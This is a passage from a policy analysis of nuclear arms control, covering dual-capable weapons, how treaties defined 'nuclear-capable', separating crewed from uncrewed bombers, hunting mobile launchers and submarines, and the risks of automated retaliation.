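*Is It a Nuke?* (Acton 2020), a study for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, points out that all American, Russian and Chinese aircraft with a nuclear mission can also carry conventional weapons. Russia and China also have ground-launched missiles with the same ambiguity. When a state mistakes a conventional weapon for a nuclear one, Acton calls it a false positive, and he calls the reverse a false negative.

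North Korea may have mistaken conventional bombers for nuclear-armed ones in 2017, when the United States flew B-1Bs near the Korean Peninsula as a conventional show of resolve. The B-1B had lost its nuclear mission in 1994, and the Air Force had later modified the aircraft so that they could not carry nuclear weapons. North Korea still called one exercise a "nuclear bomb dropping drill". This may have been propaganda, but if North Korea believed it, the modification had failed to reassure a government that had never had the chance to inspect it.

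American intelligence made the opposite mistake in Cuba in 1962. The Soviet Union had sent about 80 coastal-defence cruise missiles to the island, along with nuclear warheads for them. American intelligence spotted the missiles but judged them to be conventional, and the US military planned an invasion on that assumption.

China's DF-26, an intermediate-range missile, could cause either error. In Ploughshares' *Why the Next Shooting War Could Go Nuclear*, Acton imagines a war in which China sends out conventional DF-26s and American intelligence mistakes them for nuclear ones. Washington would see a major escalation, although China had moved no nuclear weapons. Washington might then disperse its own nuclear forces, which China could interpret as preparation for a strike.

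Acton thinks that confusion before a launch is more dangerous than confusion after it, partly because it can last much longer and give the other side time to act on its mistake. He counts an aircraft as launched only once someone has decided to attack, so a bomber on patrol has not yet launched by his definition. Uncrewed aircraft that stay up for days would lengthen the period before launch.

A restriction on uncrewed flight can easily be too wide or too narrow. Banning it for any aircraft whose type has had a nuclear role would ground aircraft that now do only conventional work. If the ban applied only while a nuclear weapon was on board, the adversary could not tell whether any given aircraft of that type was carrying one.

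### Sensors and communications that serve both kinds of war

Acton (2018) warns in *Escalation Through Entanglement* that non-nuclear weapons can increasingly threaten command and communication systems that have both nuclear and conventional uses, even those in space or far from the fighting. A state that jams an opponent's satellites to help its conventional missiles get through may also cut off part of the opponent's nuclear warning system, which could look like the start of a nuclear attack.

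Restoring communications can also look threatening. If jamming cuts a state's ordinary links, the state might launch relay aircraft that are also used to transmit nuclear orders. Its commanders may only want to contact their ships, but the adversary sees aircraft associated with nuclear war.

A ban on AI in "nuclear command systems" would be hard to apply because China and the United States define those systems differently. Su and colleagues report that in China NC3 refers mainly to command and control software, whereas the American definition includes the infrastructure for situational awareness, planning, decision-making and directing forces. The same ban might therefore cover the software in an American warning radar but not in a Chinese one.

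Neither definition solves this problem. If the rule covers every system that nuclear forces use, it will restrict missile-defence software that shares a satellite feed with nuclear warning. If it covers only systems dedicated to nuclear war, it will exempt shared satellites, which may provide the first warning of an attack. The earlier limits on warning and advice avoid both problems because they apply wherever a machine's output reaches a nuclear decision, whichever equipment produced it.

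A state could also build separate satellites for nuclear warning, so that an adversary could attack the conventional ones without touching the nuclear ones. This would be expensive, and it would work only if the adversary believed the two sets were separate. An adversary that wanted to blind the nuclear forces would also know which satellites to attack.

### Autonomy software that is the same in both

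Software that finds a route, avoids storms or returns an aircraft to base after it loses its communications link does the same job whether the aircraft carries nuclear or conventional weapons. An air force that has paid for this software will want to install it on many of its aircraft.

This problem is most likely to arise with the B-21 bomber. The US Air Force was already buying the B-21 in mid-2026, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. to Analyze Options for New Bomber* (2026). TWZ's *USAF Ready To Make All B-52s Nuclear-Capable, Load ICBMs With Multiple Warheads* reports that the bomber is to carry a new nuclear cruise missile that is still in development. If the Air Force installed software for uncrewed conventional missions across the fleet, a rival that learned of it from a spy or a contract notice might conclude that uncrewed nuclear patrols were coming.

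It makes more sense to restrict what an aircraft may do while it is able to use a nuclear weapon, such as flying without a crew, than to ban types of software. A ban on autonomous flight software in all nuclear-capable aircraft would forbid useful safety features, such as the F-35A fighter's software that takes over if the pilot is about to hit the ground. A ban on only the software written for nuclear missions would be too narrow, because engineers could write it for conventional missions and copy it to nuclear ones.

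### Whether ambiguity deters

Some strategists think that ambiguity protects the state that creates it. An invented example shows how. Suppose that a state has 200 identical mobile launchers, of which 40 carry nuclear missiles. An adversary that wants to stop conventional attacks destroys five launchers at random. The chance that it destroys at least one nuclear missile is:

1 − (160/200 × 159/199 × 158/198 × 157/197 × 156/196) ≈ 0.68

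If it destroys 20 launchers, the chance rises to about 99 per cent. An adversary that knows this has a good reason not to attack the launchers. The nuclear missiles are also harder to destroy on purpose, because the adversary would have to hit all 200 launchers to be sure of destroying them, compared with only 40 if the nuclear launchers were clearly marked. On this view, separation could weaken a second-strike capability and encourage a deliberate attack on nuclear forces.

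This resembles Thomas Schelling's idea of a threat that leaves something to chance. The state can deter an attack on a conventional launcher just by letting the adversary see that the conflict might escalate out of control, without threatening nuclear retaliation for the launcher's loss.

Governments often act as if they find ambiguity useful. Perkovich (2026) notes that they tend to keep their nuclear statements and actions ambiguous, and gives the example of March 1969, when Soviet leaders raised the alert level of their missile forces in the Far East for several days during border clashes with China. Outsiders have trouble telling whether such a change is preparation for a launch, a warning to the other side or a way to protect the forces.

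The main weakness of the argument is that it requires the adversary to know that it can't tell which weapons are nuclear. In the example above, an adversary that wrongly believed all 200 launchers were conventional would face the same 68 per cent chance of destroying a nuclear missile but would see no reason to hold back. The nuclear-armed cruise missiles in Cuba could not deter an invasion while American planners thought they were conventional. Acton similarly argues that mistaken identification, unlike uncertainty, could raise the risk of escalation.

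Uncertainty is also hard to maintain in a crisis. Leaders who lack firm intelligence may assume the worst, as American leaders did in 1962 when they treated two types of Soviet aircraft in Cuba as nuclear-armed on little direct evidence. Acton thinks assuming the worst is more likely to start a spiral of escalation than to make leaders more cautious. In 1973 the United States wrongly believed that the Soviet Union was moving nuclear warheads to Egypt. That belief helped prompt an American nuclear alert, which may have led the Soviet Union to begin one of its own.

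Neither side can cite a case that settles whether ambiguity about which weapons are nuclear prevents attacks. If it ever did, the evidence would be a decision not to strike, and governments rarely explain those decisions. It seems reasonable to treat mobile missiles and uncrewed aircraft differently. No state is known to depend on hiding nuclear weapons among its drones, but a state with few nuclear missiles may depend on hiding them among conventional ones, so forced separation could make it feel less secure.

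### Four tests for "nuclear-capable"

Any rule on separation needs a legal test for which systems count as nuclear-capable. A wider test is harder to evade but covers more conventional systems.

One test counts a platform as nuclear only when a warhead is aboard. This suits a ban on carrying nuclear weapons because it tests for the banned act. But it misses an empty bomber parked next to a weapons store, even though ground crews could perhaps load the bomber within hours. Only people with access to the aircraft could check for a warhead, by looking into the weapons bay or using radiation detectors.

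The United States neither confirms nor denies the presence of nuclear weapons on its ships, submarines and aircraft, and even allies may not be told. Scappatura and Tanter (2024), in *Nuclear-capable B-52H Stratofortress bombers*, describe how Australia accepts this policy for the B-52s it hosts, and accuse the Australian government of "willed ignorance".

Nuclear and conventional platforms could be separated by whether the unit operating them is certified for nuclear missions. A government certifies a unit after training its crews and checking their procedures. This test would exempt ordinary squadrons from the limits, but it would miss an uncertified unit that could receive nuclear weapons in an emergency. The government holds the certification records, so outsiders can only infer a unit's status from signs such as special exercises and guarded weapon stores.

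The inference is easier when a country keeps its nuclear units separate from its conventional ones. In 2020 Acton found that China appeared to have separate brigades for nuclear and conventional missiles, although their deployment areas might overlap and internal pressure to end the separation might be growing. The United States does not separate its dual-capable aircraft, and Russia seems to do so rarely. A government could also withdraw a unit's certificate the day before a patrol and restore it the day after, if the crews kept up their training.

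One test counts every aircraft or missile of a type if **any of that type has ever been equipped for nuclear weapons**. It is the easiest of the four to check because outsiders can apply it using tests, photographs and the historical record. It misses a new type until its owner equips the first one, and it would miss a secret modification. It also counts many aircraft that have no nuclear role, such as the F-35As flown by Denmark, Norway, Japan and Australia, none of which has nuclear weapons.

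Developing a new type to get round the test would normally take years, but a loose definition of "new type" could shorten that considerably. Under New START, a ballistic missile could qualify as a new type if its length differed from that of earlier types by more than 3 per cent, or about 60 centimetres for a missile 20 metres long. A missile changed in this way was still subject to New START's limits, but a rule based on a type's nuclear history would need to ensure that such a small change could not exempt a missile.

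**The type could physically carry a warhead.** The American B61 nuclear bomb weighs roughly 320 kilograms, so this test would cover airliners, lorries and fishing boats as well as most large drones. It would miss very few vehicles that could carry a warhead, and outsiders can estimate a vehicle's capacity from its size. A state could evade the test only by making smaller warheads, which would take years. But a rule that covers almost every large vehicle would either paralyse conventional forces or, more probably, accumulate many exceptions.

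Limiting warheads would avoid the need to separate nuclear from conventional platforms. Before the INF Treaty collapsed, Ryan (2017) proposed a successor that would not focus on delivery systems. That could work for a ceiling on arsenals, but a rule on autonomy has to cover the delivery vehicle because the software runs on it.

### The tests applied to six systems

The table is based on each system's public status. The large underwater drone represents a class of vehicles and is assumed to have no assigned nuclear role.

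| System and status | Warhead aboard | Unit certified | Type ever equipped | Could physically carry one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **B-21 bomber.** In procurement in 2026. Its planned nuclear cruise missile is in development. | Unlikely yet | Unknown | Unknown for now. Yes once one aircraft has the equipment. | Yes |
| **B-52H converted to conventional use.** 30 in the active fleet in early 2026. Unknown whether the Air Force has begun to convert them back. | No | No, unless converted back | Yes | Yes |
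| **F-35A fighter.** Scappatura and Tanter listed it in 2024 as a carrier of the B61. Present number of nuclear units unknown. | Only when loaded | Some units | Yes, even in countries with no nuclear role | Yes |
| **DF-26 missile.** Ploughshares refers to nuclear and conventional versions. Present number of each unknown. | Unknown from outside | Unknown. Perhaps only some brigades. | Yes | Yes |
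| **Poseidon torpedo.** In trials in October 2026 and not yet on duty. | Unlikely during trials. Likely once on duty. | Unknown, probably not yet | Yes if design for a nuclear warhead counts. Otherwise unknown. | Yes |
| **Large conventional underwater drone.** | No | No | No | Probably |

The results in the last two rows depend heavily on which test is chosen. Russia could describe Poseidon as conventional, since Putin said in 2018 that it could carry either kind of warhead. If the rule asked only whether a nuclear warhead was aboard, nobody outside Russia could easily contradict that description. The only test certain to cover Poseidon from the start also covers the conventional drone. Adding the word "designed" to the test based on type would solve most of this problem, because Russia has announced a nuclear role for Poseidon and nobody has announced one for the drone.

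The converted B-52H is nuclear-capable under two tests and conventional under the other two. The better classification depends on how long it would take to restore the aircraft's nuclear capability. The Air Force estimated that restoring it on about 30 aircraft would cost roughly $4.5 million, according to Defense News' *Air Force says restoring nukes on some B-52s would cost $4.5 million* (2024). That is about $150,000 per aircraft.

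*After New START* (Scappatura and Tanter, 2026) explains that an American law of December 2024 allows, but does not require, the Air Force to restore the bombers now that New START has expired. If the Air Force does so, it must start within 30 days of the treaty's expiry and finish by the end of 2029. After the treaty expired in February 2026, the command that runs the bombers told TWZ that it could convert the whole fleet if the president ordered it.

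Restoring all 30 would raise the number of nuclear-capable B-52Hs from 46 to 76. At up to 20 cruise missiles each, their total capacity would rise from 920 to 1,520. But Scappatura and Tanter put the existing stock at about 500 missiles, fewer than the present aircraft can carry. At first, the main effect would be that other governments could no longer rely on the conversions to identify some B-52s as conventional.

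### What past treaties relied on

The INF Treaty of 1987 dealt with warhead ambiguity by banning all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres, whether nuclear or conventional. Under Article VII, if one missile had been flight-tested or deployed for weapon delivery, every missile of that type counted as a weapon (treaty text printed in Los Angeles Times, 1987).

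The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty let the parties build a permitted missile with a stage that looked like a stage of a banned one, provided that the two stages were not interchangeable. The stages had to differ physically, so that nobody could assemble a banned missile from permitted parts. The treaty lapsed in August 2019 (Congressional Research Service, *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty*, 2019). China never joined it, so it never applied to missiles such as the DF-26.

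New START counted every re-entry vehicle on a deployed long-range ballistic missile towards the warhead limit, even if it was conventional, so a state gained nothing by claiming that a missile had a conventional payload. A bomber, however, stopped counting if its owner converted it so that it could no longer use nuclear weapons.

The American conversion of the B-52H involved small pieces of equipment. According to a 2018 Russian letter quoted by TWZ, technicians removed a switch that enables the nuclear codes, along with its interconnection box. They also fitted a plate to prevent the switch from being replaced, removed cable connectors and capped bundles of wires. The United States then had to keep the converted aircraft on the ground and open to inspection for 30 days.

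New START also required nuclear and conventional bombers of the same type to be distinguishable. If the functional differences were inside the aircraft, the owner had to add an external difference that inspectors could see, though it did not have to be visible to satellites. The United States used a pair of small fins on the rear fuselage to mark its nuclear-capable B-52Hs. Army Recognition's *Nuclear-capable B-52H Stratofortress bomber flies near Venezuela in U.S. show of force* reports that the fins let an outside observer identify a nuclear-capable B-52H near Venezuela from a photograph in 2025.

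These rules worked less well than they might seem to. The Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* calls the treaty's conversion and elimination provisions far less demanding than those of its 1991 predecessor, START. In 2018 Russia complained that it could not confirm that the converted bombers were incapable of using nuclear weapons. The low cost of restoring that capability suggests that the complaint was reasonable. The fins are also a weak signal now that the treaty is no longer in force, because the Air Force could remove them from a nuclear-capable aircraft without breaking any agreement.

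Neither treaty's wording should be copied for uncrewed aircraft without changes. The INF Treaty defines a cruise missile as an unmanned, self-propelled vehicle that uses aerodynamic lift for most of its flight (Reagan Library, 1987). That definition fits many armed drones, and Russia later accused the United States of breaking the treaty with them. The United States answered that drones, unlike missiles, return from their flights.

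New START had the opposite defect, since read literally it left out uncrewed bombers. It defined a bomber as a type of airplane, an airplane as a type of aircraft, and an aircraft as a "manned machine". Washington did not think that the treaty's term "cruise missile" covered remotely piloted airplanes either. Russia could have raised an American nuclear-armed drone as a new kind of strategic weapon, but no limit would have applied automatically. The two sides could also have disputed whether the treaty covered the B-21, which is meant to fly with or without a crew.

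### Why a software change leaves nothing to see

Suppose the United States promised to disable uncrewed flight on every nuclear-capable B-21 by deleting the software for it. The aircraft would look the same, and technicians could reinstall the software in minutes. An inspector who had examined the code would not know whether the aircraft was still flying that version a day later.

Inspectors of the converted B-52Hs could see that a switch was missing and that a blocking plate had been installed, yet Russia still was not satisfied. If a conversion consisted of deleting a file, inspectors would have much less to look at. Digital methods of checking software might partly make up for this, but they would require a military to give a rival some access to a nuclear bomber's computers.

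Removing nuclear equipment from uncrewed aircraft is therefore better than removing autonomy from nuclear-capable ones. Nuclear equipment is made up of physical parts with no conventional use, and inspectors can see whether they are there, while autonomy uses computers and sensors that the aircraft needs anyway.

The conversion should also be slow enough to reverse that other governments have a good chance of noticing the work before it is finished. A designer could leave the nuclear wiring out altogether, so that technicians would have to open the airframe to add it. That might take months, compared with days for reconnecting capped wires, though both times are guesses.

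### Wording for separation

The bans on carrying nuclear weapons without a crew can keep the narrow test, since they apply only when a weapon is aboard. The rule that tells other governments which aircraft to worry about needs a wider one. A drafter could write:

- "A nuclear-capable system is any platform or missile of a type that a party has designed, tested or equipped to use nuclear weapons."
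- "A platform ceases to be nuclear-capable when its owner has removed the equipment needed to use nuclear weapons, allowed the other parties to inspect the result and given the platform a lasting external mark."
- "No nuclear-capable aircraft may fly without a crew, whether or not it carries a nuclear weapon."

The definition should apply only to the forces of nuclear-armed states and of allies that would deliver nuclear weapons for them. Otherwise, Denmark would have to convert its F-35As before testing one without a pilot.

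The United States would have to divide its B-21 fleet. Some aircraft would keep the nuclear equipment and always have a crew, while the others could fly uncrewed but would carry only conventional weapons. The Air Force would dislike this because it could no longer use any bomber for any mission. Since the burden falls mostly on the United States, it would probably want something in return, such as a Russian promise not to leave Poseidon waiting at sea.

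The external marks would help at airfields and in photographs, but a mark such as a fin would not be visible on a stealth bomber at night. Basing the two groups at different airfields would give other governments a second clue. It would also reveal where the nuclear bombers were, although those governments can probably work that out already.

A similar rule for mobile missiles would be much harder to get. Acton thinks states are highly unlikely to give up ambiguous systems, for reasons ranging from money to organisational habit. The trend is also away from separation. In 2020 he expected a planned American nuclear cruise missile to bring ambiguity back to naval forces, and the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Nuclear Modernization Programs* (2026) reports that the United States is reacquiring theatre nuclear capabilities it gave up at the end of the Cold War.

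Acton's more modest proposals would suit these missiles better. He wants the United States, Russia and China to declare whether each type of missile and aircraft they deploy is nuclear, conventional or dual-capable, and to discuss privately any visible differences between versions. He also suggests they agree not to acquire intercontinental missiles with ambiguous warheads. Declaring a type dual-capable does not reveal which launchers hold the nuclear missiles, so it corrects the most dangerous false negatives without removing the protection that ambiguity gives a small arsenal. But a false declaration could be worse than none, because an adversary that believed it would be more confident in its mistake.

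Separation is easiest before a state has built anything. Each party could declare each new uncrewed type nuclear or conventional before first deploying it and promise never to change its role. The US Air Force plans to begin studying a successor to its current bombers in fiscal 2027, according to Arms Control Today, so there is still time to ask for separate nuclear and uncrewed versions from the start.

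## Account for conventional autonomous systems that threaten nuclear forces

A rule limited to nuclear-capable systems would not apply to a conventional drone that follows a missile submarine, because the drone is not nuclear-armed and plays no part in a launch order. If enough of these drones worked, their owner might be able to destroy another state's means of retaliation, which would give that state a reason to fire early. Specialists call attacks on nuclear forces or their command systems counterforce. A critic can fairly say that a nuclear-only rule would restrict the threatened state's nuclear systems but not the conventional weapons that threaten them.

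A state without nuclear weapons can also threaten nuclear forces. In 2025 Ukraine hit about 40 Russian aircraft, including nuclear-capable bombers, with small drones hidden in cargo trucks. CSIS's *Is the Hunt Back On?* reports that the operation took 18 months to plan, and cites estimates that it damaged or destroyed up to 70 per cent of Russia's operational strategic bombers. An agreement among the nine nuclear-armed states would not have bound Ukraine. Russia did not respond with nuclear weapons, so a conventional strike on nuclear forces need not lead to nuclear war. But Russia still had its missiles and submarines, and a state that had lost most of its deterrent might have responded differently.

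### How a hunt would work

Hunting an adversary's forces starts in peacetime. Press (2023), in *Deterrence and Arms Control in an Era of Rapid Technological Change*, describes how the United States learned Soviet forces' patrol areas, routes and communication habits, placed sensors at the points they had to pass, and practised following them whenever they went out. He thinks the United States probably does much the same today in several regions.

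To destroy a mobile missile in a war, an attacker would have to complete five steps:

1. Detect a vehicle, using radar satellites, drones that circle outside the border, or ground sensors that pick up vibration, sound or radiation.
2. Identify it as a missile launcher and not an ordinary lorry or a decoy.
3. Follow it as it moves.
4. Send its position to a weapon or to the people who control one.
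5. Hit it before it fires or hides.

Machine-learning software could sort through far more images than analysts can, and autonomous drones could stay over a search area for longer than crewed aircraft. But errors accumulate over the five steps in the chain. If each step works 95 per cent of the time, the whole chain works only 77 per cent of the time. Raising that to 95 per cent would require each step to work about 99 per cent of the time.

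Submarine hunters face a similar sequence in a much harder environment. Horowitz and colleagues explain that they must keep sensors where the submarine is likely to be, detect it, confirm its identity and fix its position. They must then track it until an armed platform comes within range, which can take hours or days. Cheap underwater drones have small, short-range sensors, and most run on batteries. Gliders that draw energy from differences in water temperature last far longer, but they are too slow to follow a submarine.

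A hypothetical drone that can detect a submarine 5 kilometres away would cover about 79 square kilometres. Watching a patrol area of a million square kilometres would take nearly 13,000 of them, or twice that if each spent half its time travelling and recharging. Five could cover a line across a strait 50 kilometres wide. Submarine hunters therefore prefer narrow passages, though Horowitz and colleagues note that only Chinese and British submarines have to go through them to reach their main targets. Each side can also jam, deceive or sink the other's drones.

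The drones would also have to transmit their detections to each other quickly, because a delay of a few minutes could be enough to lose the submarine. Underwater signals travel a short distance and carry little data, so a large network would need relays on the surface or in the air, which an enemy could jam.

### Whether nuclear forces are easier to destroy

*The New Era of Counterforce* (Lieber and Press, 2017) makes the best-known case that nuclear forces are becoming more vulnerable. States have traditionally protected nuclear weapons by hardening them, hiding them or building a lot of them. Lieber and Press argue that accurate weapons are defeating hardening, better sensors are making hiding less effective, and post-Cold War reductions have weakened the protection that large numbers gave.

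The evidence that missiles have become more accurate is strong. In 1985 a warhead from an American submarine had about a 9 per cent chance of destroying a hardened silo. The Belfer Center's *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age*, a summary of its writers' own argument, puts the chance at about 90 per cent by 2017. Autonomy has little to do with this, because silos don't move, but it matters more for forces that states built to be hard to find.

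Press later added that conventional weapons would soon be accurate enough to destroy some hardened nuclear targets, which would undermine a basic assumption of arms control. When only nuclear weapons could destroy silos, a treaty that cut both sides' missiles reduced the number of targets and the number of weapons that could destroy them. If conventional weapons can also destroy silos, the same treaty reduces the number of targets without limiting the conventional weapons that threaten them.

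Horowitz and colleagues accept that AI may help an attacker find some launchers, but doubt that it would make a disarming strike much more feasible. They think Lieber and Press assume a surprise attack in which the attacker's sensors all work and the defender does little to interfere. Lieber and Press's analysis also relies partly on satellites that pass over roads every 24 minutes. A launcher driving at an illustrative 40 kilometres an hour could be 16 kilometres away by the next pass. A research proposal published by the Stanton Foundation argues that writers who think mobile missiles are vulnerable have played down such gaps.

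A disarming strike also has to succeed everywhere at once. AI Frontiers' *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* points out that the attacker must prevent a launch on warning, destroy every submarine within minutes and catch the mobile launchers. One missed warhead could destroy a city, so even a small chance of missing one may deter the attempt.

Press replies that sceptics tend to judge each sensor alone, often in its first version, when a real hunt would combine many. Cold War history also supports him, since the United States was at times following every Soviet missile submarine at sea, and Soviet leaders often didn't know how exposed their fleet was. But Cote (2019) notes that American submarines did stay hidden. *New Era or New Error?* (2019), an exchange of letters, opens with Snyder and Pelopidas's objection that Lieber and Press gave no valid technical basis for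 doubting the American fleet's survival.

Both sides could be right, because launchers can become much easier to find and a search could still miss many of them. The answer also depends heavily on which two countries are involved, so a claim about "nuclear forces" in general is of little use to a drafter.

### Launchers and submarines in 2025 and 2026

Two wars with Iran have since provided the best evidence on launcher hunting. Israel spent years preparing for the 2025 war, including by smuggling drones into Iran, and claimed to have destroyed 120 launchers, a third of Iran's force. According to CSIS, Iran fired 150 missiles in its first two waves of retaliation and only tens in later waves.

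The American and Israeli campaign of 2026 went further. Mail.ru's *Bloomberg*, a Russian summary of Bloomberg's reporting, cites Western estimates that Iran had lost about 60 per cent of its launchers. Iranian fire at targets in the Gulf had levelled off at about 21 ballistic missiles a day, and the analyst Ankit Panda suggested that Iran might be saving its launchers. Osborn writes in *How Does Iran Still Have a Missile & Drone Arsenal?* that missile attacks had fallen by as much as 90 per cent. After more than 13,000 bombing sorties, American intelligence still assessed that Iran had a sizable arsenal, and decoys made the remaining launchers hard to count.

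Although these campaigns were impressive as conventional war, they are a discouraging model for disarming a nuclear power. The attackers controlled the air and had weeks, yet Iran kept firing throughout. An attacker with a 60 per cent chance of destroying each launcher would have less than a 1 per cent chance of destroying all of a ten-launcher force. Still, Israel and the United States did much better than the coalition that hunted Iraqi launchers in 1991, and a small nuclear power would probably notice that improvement more than the failure to destroy every launcher.

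China has reason to worry about an American first strike even as its arsenal grows. CSIS used a 2020 model by the Chinese scholar Wu Riqiang to estimate what would survive such a strike in 2035. Even if China filled its new silos with armed missiles, no more than two or three of those missiles would survive. If its mobile missiles were on high alert, at most 22 launchers would survive, with fewer than 30 working warheads. Far fewer would survive in peacetime, when the launchers sit in known garrisons.

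The model's result depends on guesses about how often American sensors would find a launcher, and nuclear warheads cause most of the destruction. CSIS also thinks it would be dangerous for the United States to try such a strike. Washington would have to keep many warheads back for Russia, its conventional missiles could not reach the silo fields deep inland, and it could not count on controlling the air over China.

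The newest evidence on submarines favours the sceptics. Sanchez (2026), in *Seeing Through “Transparent Oceans”*, examined quantum sensors, AI, space-based sensors and advanced acoustics. He found that only using AI to process sound from passive sonar would improve detection, and only gradually. He considers a threat to missile submarines highly unlikely in the coming decades. His finding also weakens Press's point about combining sensors, since combining technologies that contribute nothing would not help much.

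An article from City St George's, a university in London, predicts that AI and drones will leave submarines unable to move unseen. DW describes a Chinese team that wants to build a self-learning detection network to scan the ocean in real time. That network is still an ambition, and Sanchez's study is the better guide to what is likely. However, the study's reassurance applies only to submarines that are survivable now. China's submarines are much noisier than American or Russian ones, and usually only one of its six is on patrol.

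### Plans to disable missiles before launch

The US military uses the phrase "left of launch" for stopping a missile before it takes off, by cyberattack, sabotage or an air strike. The New Republic's *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine* traces the first public use of the phrase to a 2014 memo between the heads of the Army and Navy. A 2019 US review of missile defence included attacks on launchers alongside interceptors. Laura Grego of the Union of Concerned Scientists judged that this amounted to a first-strike capability.

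Plans for Golden Dome, the missile shield that the United States hopes to complete by 2035, now include attacking missiles before launch. General Michael Guetlein, who runs the project, has said that these "left-of-launch" counterattacks will be a core component. Russia and China objected in a joint statement that the project encourages the development of ways to destroy missiles before launch.

AI would help to decide when and where to strike. DSIAC's *Deep in the Pentagon, a Secret AI Program* describes earlier American research on software to anticipate the launch of a nuclear-capable missile and to track mobile launchers in North Korea and elsewhere. The New Republic also looked at Rhombus Power, a company with an Air Force contract for decision software. Its product made about 32,000 predictions in 2023, and 25,000 of them (78 per cent) were accurate. That rate does not show how well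 software could predict something as rare as a nuclear launch. Because launches are so rare, most predictions of one would probably be false alarms, as are most alarms from even a very accurate warning system. Acting on a false alarm would mean bombing a nuclear force that had not been about to fire.

Supporters can answer that destroying a missile on the ground might save a city, and that an enemy who expects to lose its missiles may never start a war. This argument is most persuasive when the enemy has only a few missiles, but such a state will also be the quickest to conclude that it must use them early. Public statements, contracts and job advertisements show that the Pentagon is interested in these methods but reveal little about whether they work, and a worried adversary is unlikely to wait for proof.

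### Why small forces worry sooner

If an attacker has a 95 per cent chance of destroying each of 50 launchers, and the outcomes are independent, its chance of destroying all of them is 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8 per cent. The table shows how this chance changes with the number of launchers.

| Launchers | Chance of destroying each one | Chance that none survives | Average number that survive |
|---|---|---|---|
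| 10 | 95% | 60% | 0.5 |
| 10 | 99% | 90% | 0.1 |
| 50 | 95% | 8% | 2.5 |
| 50 | 99% | 61% | 0.5 |
| 200 | 95% | Less than 0.01% | 10 |
| 200 | 99% | 13% | 2 |

As sensors improve, small forces become vulnerable first. An attacker would need about a 93 per cent chance of destroying each launcher to have an even chance of eliminating all 10 launchers in a small force. It would need 98.6 per cent for a force of 50 and 99.7 per cent for a force of 200.

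The two governments would read the same row of the table very differently. With 10 launchers and a 95 per cent chance of destroying each, the attacker faces a 40 per cent risk that at least one nuclear missile survives, which should deter almost anybody. The owner sees a 60 per cent chance of losing all 10. Because the attacker keeps its sensors secret, the owner also doesn't know the real chance of losing each launcher and may plan for a higher one.

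In practice, attacks on launchers do not succeed or fail independently. The whole hunt relies on the same satellites, software and communications, so one fault can affect every attack. Suppose that the hunt works well nine times in ten, with a 99 per cent chance of destroying each launcher. In the remaining case, a shared fault, such as software that mistakes decoys for launchers, reduces that chance to 59 per cent. The average chance is still 95 per cent, so 2.5 of the 50 launchers survive on average. But the chance that none survives is about 54 per cent, compared with 8 per cent if attacks were independent, and when the shared fault occurs, about 20 launchers survive.

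Shared causes therefore make both complete success and disastrous failure more likely. The attacker could not easily predict which would occur, which is a strong reason for caution. This gives the defender little reassurance, because a single spy or broken code might reveal every launcher at once.

### What a frightened state gains from automation

If Horowitz and colleagues are right that insecure states accept riskier automation, better launcher-hunting will make a ban on automated retaliation harder to keep. China, like Perimeter, gives their claim some support. Chinese officials reportedly worry more about missing a real attack than about false alarms, which is partly why China has invested in AI for military decisions. But China has also accepted human control of nuclear weapons and has responded to vulnerability mainly by building more missiles, which suggests that insecurity doesn't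 inevitably lead to automation.

It matters whether the state fears losing its weapons or losing the ability to give orders. After a hypothetical first strike, one state has a 75 per cent chance that enough weapons survive and an 80 per cent chance that an order reaches them, so it has a 60 per cent chance of retaliating through its human chain. For a second state, those chances are 98 and 99 per cent, so it has a 97 per cent chance of retaliating. The table compares the human chain with two kinds of automation, and all its figures are invented.

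| Method of retaliation | First state | Second state |
|---|---|---|
| Human chain | 60% | 97% |
| Machine that waits for nuclear explosions | 75% | 98% |
| Machine that fires on warning | 99% | 99% |

If an attack stops a state's launch order from getting through, an automated system that waits for the attack to land can still retaliate, but only if launchers survive. Drones that hunt launchers therefore push an insecure state towards the more dangerous kind of system, which fires before the attack arrives.

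Suppose that this machine gives each state a 1 per cent risk of a false launch over ten years, and that it cuts the chance of a deliberate attack from 5 to 0.5 per cent for the first state and from 0.6 to 0.5 per cent for the second. The machine would then lower the first state's total risk of nuclear war from 5 to about 1.5 per cent, but raise the second state's from 0.6 to about 1.5 per cent.

The first state would break even with automation at a false-launch risk of about 4.5 per cent. At the 31 per cent risk in the earlier illustration, where the warning system had no human check, automation would leave both states much worse off. The first state is therefore likely to keep to a ban only if its leaders believe the machine would be unreliable, or if something else makes their forces safer. They might well convince themselves that their engineers had made it reliable. Because the system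 is mostly software, they could also sign the ban and keep the system in reserve.

Obeying the ban could also leave the first state more tempted to fire early. Its leaders could still order a launch on warning themselves. If launching on warning raised their chance of retaliating from 60 to 90 per cent, they would have a strong reason to do it in a crisis, while the second state would gain almost nothing by doing the same. Defense Priorities reports that some observers think smaller nuclear states have an incentive to "go early and go massively" for this reason.

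The ban is still worth having in that case, because a machine that fires on warning cannot doubt a false warning as a person can. That argument is weaker against a system that waits for nuclear explosions, so if negotiators have to concede something, they should give up the ban on backups that pass authority to an officer.

### Companion measures

A nuclear rule could be paired with limits on the conventional systems that make states insecure. Lieber and Press give a general reason to doubt that governments would accept such limits. The sensors and precise weapons that threaten nuclear forces also help win conventional wars, so militaries will keep improving them whatever they think about counterforce. Governments are therefore more likely to accept limits on how they use these systems than limits on owning them.

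**Keeping drones out of submarine patrol areas.** States could agree to keep submarine-hunting drones out of the waters where missile submarines patrol. Stefanick (2025) explains that Chinese and Russian missile submarines stay fairly close to home, where ships and aircraft can protect them. Russia's probably use the Barents and Kara Seas and the Sea of Okhotsk, and China's the South China and Yellow Seas. American submarines patrol the open ocean, so the United States would gain little from closed zones.

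American admirals would have other objections. Their forces would lose the peacetime practice they need to hunt submarines in a war, although that loss is what would reassure the other side. Attack submarines and warships could also shelter in the zone during a war. In the South China Sea, a zone might look like acceptance of China's territorial claims. A ban on following missile submarines with drones, which left all vessels free to pass, would avoid the last two problems. But a crew that complained about being followed would reveal that it had heard the drone, and few navies would want to disclose that.

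Each state could promise not to attack the other's nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) systems, whether with missiles or through cyberspace. This would address a danger that Horowitz and colleagues find especially worrying, in which an autonomous weapon hits a regional command post connected to the nuclear forces, or cyber software enters a nuclear network on its own.

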